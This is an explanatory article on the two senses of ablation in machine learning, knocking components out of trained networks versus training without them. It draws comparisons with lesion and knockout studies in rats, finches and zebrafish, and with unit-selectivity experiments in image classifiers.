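# Knocking Out Parts of a Trained Neural Network versus Training Without Them

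## Two experiments that are both called ablation

In machine learning, ablation means removing part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Researchers do this to neural networks in two ways. In a knock-out, they disable the part in a trained network and measure how much worse the network performs. They can also train new networks without the part and compare them with networks that have it. The results can differ greatly. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, tried both methods on the same blocks of a network that labels positions along a genome, and the blocks' measured contribution was 8 to 16 times higher with knock-outs than with retraining.

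### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its smallest part is the unit, or neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The activations of a layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space corresponds to a weighted mixture of units. Directions matter because networks often spread a piece of information over many units.

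The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It may be the average squared error or, for a language model, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss on a dataset. A seed fixes the random choices, and runs with different seeds yield different networks. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset.

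Most current language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model carries a vector, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so if h is the stream before the layer and f(h) is what the layer computes, the stream afterwards is h + f(h). Inside a layer, attention heads fetch information from other tokens, and each head has its own learned rule to select them. A module of ordinary units, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token separately.

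Each layer adds its output f(h) to the stream h, so a researcher can disable a layer by leaving out f(h) and passing h along unchanged. To remove a direction, the researcher subtracts the stream's component along it, which leaves h − (h·d)d, where d is a unit vector in that direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) does this at three points in every layer, so that no layer can write to the direction anywhere in the forward pass.

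Normalization layers keep activations in a steady range, which makes training easier. They subtract a mean μ, divide by a standard deviation σ, and apply a learned scale γ and shift β, so an activation x becomes γ(x − μ)/σ + β. Some designs compute μ and σ from a single token's vector, while others use the whole sequence, which lets every position influence every other through the average. Because μ and σ depend on many activations, knocking out part of the network before such a layer also rescales the remaining activations.

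### Where the word came from

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) traces the term "ablation" to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who borrowed it from biology in a mid-1970s tutorial on speech understanding. The speech programs combined several hand-built sources of knowledge. Newell argued that even the people who had built every module could not say how much each one contributed, and that switching a module off was a practical way to find out. This method works only if the rest of the system keeps more or less working without the module. Many early AI programs stopped working when a module was removed, so researchers could replace it with a crude substitute instead.

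Biologists have been cutting tissue out of brains for well over a century to see which abilities are lost. Knock-outs follow that model closely, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats lesion studies and the disabling of activations as the same kind of intervention. But as neural networks spread, "ablation" came to mean something else in much of the literature. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), Lillian, Meyes and Meisen objected that the ablation studies of their day, which altered a network's layers or structure, resembled a parameter search more than surgery. They took trained networks that steered a robot's metal loop along a bent wire, divided one layer's neurons into ten groups, and zeroed the groups one at a time. Some groups shifted the steering strongly in one direction, but no single removal eliminated the ability to make a given movement.

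Researchers still use the word in both senses. In interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute what they compute, an ablation is a knock-out, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives "knockout" as a synonym. In a paper that proposes a new architecture, the ablation table usually lists variants trained with one component missing or changed. Planning these experiments is so routine that *AblationBench* (2025) tests how well AI systems can do it, and its instructions count both removing and changing part of a method as ablation. Hütten and colleagues remark that researchers often run such experiments to justify a design choice after the fact, and less often to learn how the model works inside.

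Researchers have run both experiments on the object detector DETR, which has an encoder, a stack of attention layers that processes image features, followed by a decoder that picks out the objects. According to Hütten and colleagues, DETR's designers found that leaving out the whole encoder before training lowered average precision by 3.9 points. Hütten and colleagues instead took a trained DETR and set a random half of the weights in the encoder's attention projections to zero. A score for how well the predicted boxes fit the objects fell by 39 points, from about 70. The two drops can't be compared exactly because the metrics differ. But Hütten and colleagues had predicted from the designers' results that the encoder would be the least sensitive of the main components, and it turned out to be the most sensitive. A plausible reason is that a decoder trained without an encoder learns to use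 the raw image features, while a decoder trained with one depends on the encoder's output, which the knock-out corrupts.

### Two costs

The difference is easier to keep hold of in symbols. Let f be one trained network, c a component of it, and L the loss on test data. The knock-out cost of c is

K = L(f with c's output replaced) − L(f),

with every weight left as it was. For the retraining cost, let f₁, f₂, … be networks trained with the component, each from its own seed, and g₁, g₂, … networks trained without it. Then

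R = average of L(g₁), L(g₂), … − average of L(f₁), L(f₂), …

K is a property of one particular network, while R depends on the architecture, dataset and training procedure together and may change with longer training runs or a larger dataset. K also takes far less compute to measure, because a knock-out needs some forward passes while R needs several complete training runs. For a large language model, that difference alone often determines which experiment researchers run.

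Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, measured K in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with 6 layers of standard attention and 18 layers of linear attention, a substitute that needs less compute. The intact model had a loss of 2.03. Skipping the six standard attention layers raised the loss to 6.44, so K = 4.41. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 7.6 to 625.

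For comparison, Borobia and colleagues also skipped six layers at random, in five trials. In the four trials that kept the first layer, perplexity averaged only 350, so skipping the attention layers did more damage than that. The other trial happened to skip the first layer, and its perplexity reached 204,370. That one result raised the average across all five trials to 41,154, which would make the loss of the attention layers look mild.

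None of this directly shows how well a model would do if it had fewer attention layers from the start. For that, Borobia and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues, who trained 72 models with different mixtures of standard and linear attention layers. Wang and colleagues found that one standard layer for every three to six linear ones was enough to match a transformer at recalling information from its context.

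K can also be negative. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked in two models for attention heads that became active only after the models were fine-tuned to reason at length, then set the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference of one problem. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40.0 to 53.3 percent, a difference of four. Zeroing two other groups of heads in the larger model raised its score about as much, so the gain is hard to attribute to anything special about the reasoning heads.

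### A network with two units

K and R can differ even when every measurement is exact, as in the following small example. The target is a number x with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has two units that both have the value x. The output is w₁x + w₂x, and the loss is the average squared error. Training has brought the weights to a sum of 1, so the output equals x and the loss is 0.

If we replace the first unit's output with 0, the network outputs w₂x, so the error is x − w₂x = w₁x and the loss is w₁². By the same argument, knocking out the second unit gives a loss of w₂². A network trained with only one of the units has a loss of 0, because the weight of the remaining unit goes to 1.

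| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Knock out unit 1 | Knock out unit 2 | Knock out both | Train without one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With weights (1, 0), knocking out each unit in turn makes the first look vital and the second idle, although both carry the same information. With (1/2, 1/2), the network has redundancy. Removing either unit does little damage, and the damage from the two single removals adds up to only half the damage from removing both. The weights (2, −1) show co-adaptation. Each weight makes sense only alongside the other, and removing the first unit does four times as much damage as removing both.

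All three networks have the same loss, and the one that training produces depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the signal that weight multiplies. Here the two signals are identical, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its initial value, which the seed sets. K therefore varies from seed to seed, while R stays at 0.

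In this example the retrained network always does at least as well as the damaged one. This would be true much more widely if training always found the best weights an architecture allows, because a network with a unit zeroed is one of the networks that training without the unit could have reached. But real training may not find the best weights. Normalization layers, for instance, are useful largely because they make training go well, and leaving them out can hurt for that reason alone.

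### What to put in the gap

Later layers in a trained network still need an input from a knocked-out component, so the researcher has to choose a value to replace its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the usual choices: zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on some other input, a method many papers call resampling.

The replacement value can affect the loss more than the component does. In the earlier example of two units with weights (1/2, 1/2), suppose x has mean 10 instead of 0, still with variance 1. Replacing the first unit's output with zero gives an error of x/2 and a loss of (100 + 1)/4, or 25.25. Replacing it with its average, 10, gives a loss of 0.25, and replacing it with its value on another random input gives 0.5. The unit carries the same information in all three cases, so the hundredfold difference in loss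 comes entirely from the replacement value.

Zero is the most common replacement value but the hardest to defend because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. The average can be a value the component never takes, as when a unit that is always either −1 or +1 averages 0. A resampled value is realistic on its own but may be inconsistent with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original input.

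Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from knocking out a component into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input, which is what a researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does by inserting false information. The replacement can make the network treat one input as if it were another, or it can produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. The later layers may not respond sensibly to a combination they weren't trained on, and the extra errors make the component seem more important than it is.

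*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions push activations outside the network's natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise a related problem with how much of a signal an ablation removes. They studied neurons that help language models judge statements true or false, and put every replacement value on a scale where 1 leaves the neuron's true-or-false signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Replacing the neuron's activation with zero or with the average had effects that fell at different points on this scale from prompt to prompt. An experimenter who believes that the signal is gone may therefore have removed only part of it, or reversed it.

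Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. They find this constant by starting from the component's average and adjusting it by gradient descent, with all the weights frozen. No other replacement that ignores the current input can give a lower loss, because any other constant is at best equal and a random replacement's loss is an average over the losses of constants. Any additional loss from another such method must therefore be due to spoofing.

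They tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model has to name John as the recipient. For the median component, the increase in loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the increase under zeroing, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 33.0 percent of that under averaging. So on this task, most of the increase from the standard knock-outs of a typical component was due to the inserted value. Li and Janson measured loss against the intact model's predictions rather than the right answers, so a knock-out that improved the model's answers would still have increased the loss. They also concede that some spoofing can remain, because every value a component can take may convey something to later layers.

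Optimal ablation does not correct for redundancy or co-adaptation. In the table above, zero is the best constant for each single unit, yet the knock-out costs range from 0 to 4 while the retraining cost is 0. Optimal ablation also doesn't prevent self-repair, in which other components offset part of the damage within the same forward pass. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that many papers don't state their replacement value, their metric, or the data used to compute the averages.

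### Three ways to train without something

Training without a component also requires choosing how to remove it. The simplest method is to delete the module from the architecture, as in DETR's encoder ablation. This ensures that the component is absent but also shrinks the network, so part of any drop in the retrained network's performance may reflect its smaller capacity, unless the researcher adds parameters elsewhere to compensate.

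Many interesting components are not modules that anyone designed. They are habits that ordinary attention heads or units pick up during training, and there is no line of code to delete. A researcher can instead penalise the habit by training on

total loss = task loss + λP,

where P measures how strongly the network shows the property and λ sets how much that counts. The architecture stays the same size. If λ is too small, the property survives; if it is too large, the penalty may disrupt learning that has nothing to do with the property. The network may also end up doing the same job in a form that P does not register, in which case a low retraining cost says little about whether the job mattered.

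The remaining method is to remove the incentive, by changing the data or the architecture so that the component would no longer lower the loss. For example, a head that continues repeated phrases is useless on text where phrases never repeat. Similarly, each head in a standard transformer must spread a fixed total of attention over the tokens, even when none of them is useful, so a design that lets heads attend to nothing removes the need for a token that absorbs the excess. The component could still form under this method, so the researcher has to check that it didn't. If a network retrained after a deletion performs as well as the original, the rest of the network managed the task without the module, but the same result after removing an incentive may only mean that the component was no longer needed.

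## Silencing versus permanent loss in rats, songbirds and zebrafish

Biologists can also test a part by disabling it in an animal that already has an ability, or by studying an animal that learned or developed without it. Either method can show the larger effect. Rats keep a learned skill after losing their motor cortex, but rats that lose it before training fail to learn that skill. Zebrafish with a disabling mutation in one gene can look healthy, although suppressing the same gene in normal embryos severely damages their blood vessels.

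### Lesions and double dissociations

In a lesion study, researchers infer that if a patient loses an ability after damage to one part of the brain, that part probably contributed to it. This inference can be wrong because the lost ability may be the most demanding one, which would suffer from damage almost anywhere. Neuropsychologists therefore compare tasks. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation, and two patients with opposite patterns form a double dissociation.

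In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria gives a classic example from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regularly spelled word and every made-up word, but only 47 percent of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, because each did well where the other did badly. Many psychologists concluded that the brain has separate reading modules for storing whole words and applying spelling rules.

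Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged this inference by damaging an artificial network. As Bullinaria describes it, the network learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, and those meanings to pronunciations. A word's meaning was a pattern over 98 units, and a small group of "clean-up" units helped the network settle into the right pattern. Removing connections from the spelling units mainly hurt the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly hurt the reading of concrete words. Two patients differ in the same way. PW read 67 percent of concrete words and 13 percent of abstract words, while CAV read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract words.

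Both sets of connections handled both kinds of word, but to different degrees. Plaut had given concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made more use of the clean-up units. Abstract words depended more on the direct connections from spelling.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism that still showed apparent double dissociations, which were the two tails of a bell curve of performance. Bullinaria replies that such accidents are typical of small networks, where losing one unit can change the output drastically, and that they disappear in networks with many more units than the task requires. Bullinaria also considers the dispute with Plaut largely about terminology, since Plaut's two lesion sites contributed differently to the two kinds of word. On either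 view, a double dissociation can show that two sites do different things without showing that each site is devoted to one task.

### A skill that needs the motor cortex only for learning

The effect of a lesion also depends on when it happens. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, typically 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements to fill the gap. Destroying the motor cortex after training had no discernible effect on these sequences, even on the first day of renewed training. But rats lesioned before training could not acquire such sequences. That comparison involved 11 lesioned and 15 intact rats, according to slides by Olveczky (2015), who led the research.

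The result surprised the laboratory. Ölveczky had assumed, like nearly everyone in the field, that learned movements originate in the motor cortex, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). Kawai and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex instead "tutors" deeper brain circuits, which can then perform the skill on their own.

In network terms, permanently knocking out the part after training barely reduced performance, while training without it reduced performance a lot. This is the reverse of what happened in the two-unit network. A part can matter for learning without mattering for performance, so a harmless knock-out does not show that a network could have learned without that part.

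Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced two inputs to the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in movement. Rats needed the input from the motor cortex to learn the skill, but silencing it after learning had no effect. Silencing the input from the thalamus, another deep structure, disrupted the learned skill and prevented the rats from relearning it.

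Some learned movements do require the motor cortex, however. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that animals trained to reach for a food pellet needed the cortex both to start and to carry out the reach, possibly because reaching requires precise aim, while the lever task mainly requires timing. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) compared heavily practised sequences with sequences that rats had to adapt to external cues, and concluded that the motor cortex's role depends on how much flexibility the task demands. A lesion result for one motor skill may therefore not hold for another.

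### Why brief silencing did more damage than destruction

In the same lever task, the motor cortex looks essential when researchers silence it briefly but not when they destroy it. Ölveczky's group discovered this by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Trained rats could no longer do the task when the researchers injected them with muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons. During one injection, Ölveczky damaged a rat's motor cortex and decided to destroy that part permanently to see whether the effect would be the same. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

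Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) followed this up in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They injected five trained rats on the side of the brain opposite the preferred paw, and tested them for only ten minutes at a time so that the rats could not learn to compensate. All five did much worse, and their paw movements became irregular. The drug did more harm than the earlier lesions, although it reached a far smaller volume of tissue than the lesions had destroyed. They also used light to activate the motor cortex in five other rats during the task. This disrupted the skill too, although the same light caused no visible movement when the rats were at rest.

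An animal may recover from a permanent lesion because the area was never directly involved or because another area took over, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out. Relearning is unlikely in the rats, because they had no practice after the lesion and still made the same idiosyncratic movements as before. But another circuit could already have been able to produce those movements. *Methods matter* describes such a case in eye movements, which two brain areas can each trigger through separate connections. Destroying either area causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. Removing one part at a time would miss this redundancy, as it did in the two-unit network with equal weights.

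Otchy and colleagues studied brief silencing in zebra finches because researchers have mapped the brain circuit for song in much more detail. An area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which generates the timing of the song. When the team destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds sang normally once they resumed singing two days later. When the team silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, their songs degraded within minutes and resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. Injections slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not cause the degradation.

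The birds had not sung for two days after surgery, so what happened in between was unknown. Otchy and colleagues therefore implanted electrodes in 11 birds and destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80 percent of Nif on that side, HVC's resting activity dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. The birds started singing again after about 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and by the third, HVC's activity during song differed from its earlier pattern by no more than normal drift.

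Diaschisis is the clinical term for the temporary disturbance of an intact brain area after damage to a distant one. Otchy and colleagues think that HVC recovered through homeostatic regulation, in which neurons adjust their own excitability to keep their activity in a normal range. They tested the idea in a simulation of HVC as a chain of 1,200 neurons in 80 groups, with each group activating the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons stopped firing, and the activity slowed or died out partway along the chain. Once each neuron could adjust its firing threshold, the chain worked again. After the lesions, the birds' songs also slowed and broke off early before they recovered. Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and the explanation is weaker for the rats because nobody had mapped the relevant circuits.

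Otchy and colleagues call an area "instructive" for a behavior if it supplies essential information or computation, and "permissive" if the behavior merely depends on the area being active. In their simulation, Nif sends each HVC neuron the same sequence of signals in every song, so its input contains no information about how songs differ. Silencing this input breaks the simulated song, but replacing it with a recording would leave the song unchanged.

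In an artificial network, replacing a component's output with zero can make the component look essential even if later layers rely on it only for a steady input. Nif looked essential under muscimol for the same reason.

### A mutation that switched on its own backup

Geneticists call an animal with a disabling mutation a "knockout", but the animal develops with the mutation from the start, which is closer to training a network without a component than to removing one after training. They call suppressing an intact gene a "knockdown". Below, the two kinds of animal are called "mutants" and "suppressed embryos".

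Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, compared suppressing a gene with mutating it in zebrafish. The gene, egfl7, helps to form blood vessels. To suppress it, they injected embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops cells from making protein from a gene's messenger RNA. This reduced the protein by about 80 percent and caused severe blood vessel defects. The mutants had a deletion of four DNA letters that cut the protein short. Fewer than 5 percent of them had brain haemorrhages, and they had no other obvious defects and grew into fertile adults.

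Rossi and colleagues found evidence against the simplest explanation, that the morpholino was toxic and the gene was unimportant. They injected the offspring of fish that each carried one mutated copy, so a quarter of the offspring should have been mutants. A toxic morpholino should have harmed the mutants as often as their siblings. If it acted by blocking the gene, it should have harmed them less often, because they had little or no working protein to lose. Of 32 injected embryos with damaged vessels, only 3 were mutants, instead of the 8 expected from toxicity. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 was. They also saw defects when they used a different method to block production of the gene's RNA.

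Rossi and colleagues then looked for what protected the mutants. Of more than 6,000 proteins, only Emilin3a differed significantly between mutants and normal embryos. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants, and it shares an important section with the missing protein. RNA measurements showed that two related genes were also more active in the mutants. None of the three genes was more active in suppressed embryos. When they injected suppressed embryos with RNA for Emilin proteins, circulation recovered in a significant proportion of them, which is strong evidence that these proteins can do at least part of the missing protein's work.

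The near-normal mutants therefore show that fish can get the function of egfl7 from other genes, not that blood vessels can do without that function. Similarly, if a network retrained without a part performs almost as well as before, it may not need that part's function, or other parts may have taken it over.

In a second example, Sztal, McKaige and colleagues (2018) reported in *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* that zebrafish with a mutated muscle gene had only mild defects because a related gene became more active. Suppressing the intact gene caused much more serious muscle problems. Similar compensation occurs in other organisms. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace the first report of a response to a disabled gene to yeast in 1969.

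Later research explains why only the mutants compensate. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* describes how some mutations put a stop signal too early in a gene's messenger RNA. The cell destroys the faulty RNA, and this process also helps to activate related genes by chemically changing the proteins that package DNA. A morpholino doesn't set off this response because it leaves the RNA's sequence intact. Some mutants don't show the response either, and younger fish can lack it even when older fish with the same mutation have it. In many other cases, the difference between mutants and suppressed embryos comes from toxic or unintended effects of the morpholino.

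This mechanism also limits the comparison with training. A network trained without a component compensates because gradient descent lowers the loss using whatever parts remain, whereas the fish cells respond to faulty RNA whether or not the missing protein was useful. The suppressed embryos were also still developing when they lost the protein, so they match a trained network less closely than the trained rats do.

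### The Donkey Kong transistor

In animals, compensation and imprecise lesions make it hard to tell whether the reasoning behind lesion studies is itself at fault. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided both problems by studying a simulated MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The chip is deterministic and never learns, and engineers fully understand its design. Jonas and Kording removed one of its 3,510 transistors at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

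Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. The remaining few hundred included transistors that only one game needed. By ordinary lesion reasoning, the chip has some transistors specialized for Donkey Kong and others specialized for Space Invaders.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two numbers, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the missing transistor made possible. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among these three games may be vital to a fourth, and one whose removal affects none of them may matter to a program that uses a different instruction. The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed to start, but a game can need a transistor that isn't specific to it.

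Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single mathematical operation, because a failure would then point to that operation. Researchers can set up such a test more easily in a neural network than in a brain, by choosing inputs that differ in one respect and measuring how much the knock-out hurts performance on each. But even a large drop on one narrow task doesn't show that the component is useless for untested tasks.

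### What a network allows that an animal does not

Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that researchers can record every unit, know every weight, make exact ablations, and know every example the network was trained on. They can also restore a damaged network perfectly, or copy a network and damage each copy differently. Ölveczky's group could only compare different rats, whereas network researchers can train networks with and without a component from the same seeds, which is as close as possible to giving one individual two different upbringings.

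The other main difference is that an animal keeps changing after the damage, because its neurons regulate their activity and it learns from whatever it does next. Muscimol is the nearest equivalent to a knock-out because it leaves little time for either. A permanent lesion in an adult is closer to recovery training, in which a network continues to train after losing a component. The rats and finches, however, recovered without practising the task. A mutation or a lesion made before training is closer to training a network without the component.

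A network with frozen weights has no such recovery time. Self-repair may offset some of the damage, but any remaining disturbance persists on every run. A researcher who suspects such a disturbance can make small adjustments before measuring the loss. For example, if an image network's normalization layers use averages stored during training, the researcher can measure those averages again after the knock-out without changing the learned weights. If performance returns, the original drop came largely from a shift in the scale of the activations, much as the finches' songs failed because HVC had suddenly lost its usual level of input.

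## Single units in image classifiers, with and without dropout

Neuroscientists have long described single neurons by what makes them fire, and many researchers describe the units of artificial networks the same way. In an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes such as "bedroom" or "waterfall", some units respond mostly to one class. Researchers who knocked out such units got seemingly conflicting results about whether the network needs them to recognise that class. Later, two researchers trained networks whose units were much less specialised, and some of those networks were more accurate than ordinary ones.

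### An index of class selectivity

Class selectivity is the degree to which a unit responds more to one class than to the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured it with an index modelled on those of neuroscience. For each unit, they averaged the activation over the test images of each class. They then compared the highest of these class averages, μ_max, with the unit's average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

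selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit with an average activation of 3 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and 1 for a unit that only one class activates. It stays between 0 and 1 because these units use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero.

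Most of the networks in this section are convolutional, so they apply each small filter at every position in the image and produce a map of activations for each filter. Morcos and colleagues treated each map as one unit, averaging over it to compute selectivity and setting all of it to a fixed value to knock the unit out.

The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, although the network may depend on that unit. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about class in general, and got similar results.

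### Memorised labels and selective units

Morcos and colleagues studied a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits; an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes; and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They set units to zero because setting them to their averages did more damage in a test on CIFAR-10. Li and Janson found that zeros did more damage than averages in GPT-2 Small. A plausible reason for the difference is that ReLU units often output zero, so later layers regularly receive that value but may rarely receive the average.

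Morcos and colleagues first looked at which networks depend most on individual units. They shuffled some or all of the training labels, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck". A network can learn such labels only by memorising them. They then knocked out more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. All the networks started near 100 percent, but those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner. The researchers had expected this because memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random knock-out is more likely to hit a unit the network uses.

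The pattern also appeared in networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying the random seed and the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The five that generalised best to new images withstood knock-outs better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with different training settings, robustness to knock-outs had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy (on a scale from −1, for opposite orderings, to 1, for identical ones). Cumulative knock-outs may therefore help predict how well a network generalises, at least on simple datasets.

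Morcos and colleagues then knocked out units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with how much the network's performance fell without it. If the network relied mainly on selective units, the two should rise together. The rank correlation was only 0.095 on MNIST, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, too, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying networks by focusing on such units may mislead researchers.

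### Damage that the average hides

The losses in that comparison were averages over all classes, which can hide a large loss on a few. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) looked at the classes separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. One of their networks, AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. When they knocked it out, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percent.

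These losses barely lower overall accuracy because there are so many classes. If accuracy on one class out of 365 falls by 23 points and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Some classes also gained slightly when Zhou and colleagues removed a unit, which offset part of the loss.

The bed unit was one of many that mattered to particular classes. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percent. Zhou and colleagues also removed several units in sequence, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the target class by about 28 percent, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 percent. Removing random sets of the same size made a negligible difference.

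With 365 classes, the worst-hit class will show some loss by chance, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues got one by removing random directions, each a mixture of many units, instead of single units. The worst-hit classes lost less than they did when single units were removed, which makes chance an unlikely explanation and suggests that single units are more specialised than arbitrary mixtures of them.

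Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective unit tended to lower overall accuracy less. But removing such a unit did more damage to the class it affected most. Selectivity also helped to predict which class that would be. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the units of three networks and tested it on two others trained from different seeds. It correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38 percent of the units, compared with about 0.3 percent for random guessing.

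The two results are therefore compatible. A selective unit can matter a great deal for bedrooms and very little for the other 364 classes.

### Comparing units within a layer

Redundancy is another reason to distrust single knock-outs. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore ranked units by how informative or selective they were and removed them cumulatively, starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking. They used small networks without convolutions and averaged each result over at least 35 seeds. Their selectivity measure compared how often a unit was active for its most distinctive class with how often it was active overall, which differs from the index above.

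When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a network together, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the units with the least information about the class did more harm than removing units at random, and ranking by selectivity made little consistent difference. When they ranked each layer separately, the result reversed in networks with ReLU units, where removing a layer's most informative or most selective units generally did the most damage.

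They explain the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two units in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and knocking them out reduces performance by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two units in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and knocking them out reduces performance by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but across the whole network the selective units look unimportant because they are all in the second layer, where removing any unit does little damage.

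In these networks, units in later layers were usually more informative about the class, but also more redundant. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which had 500 units, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the top-ranked ones to destroy the network's ability to classify, even though 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. Removing units one at a time from such a layer would make almost all of them seem unimportant.

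Simpson's paradox probably does not account for everything Morcos and colleagues found. They also computed the correlation within each layer. On CIFAR-10, most of the negative correlation came from within the early layers, which differences between layers can't explain, while the later layers showed no relationship. The two groups' networks also differed in other ways. Morcos and colleagues used convolutional networks with batch normalization, a training aid described below, and Amjad and colleagues' results were much less clear when they used batch normalization too.

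Amjad and colleagues also describe how a ranking can miss important units. Suppose two units are each either on or off, and an image belongs to class A if exactly one of them is on and to class B otherwise. Each unit may be on equally often for both classes, so it has no selectivity and carries no information about the class on its own, even though the two units together determine the class.

### Training against selectivity

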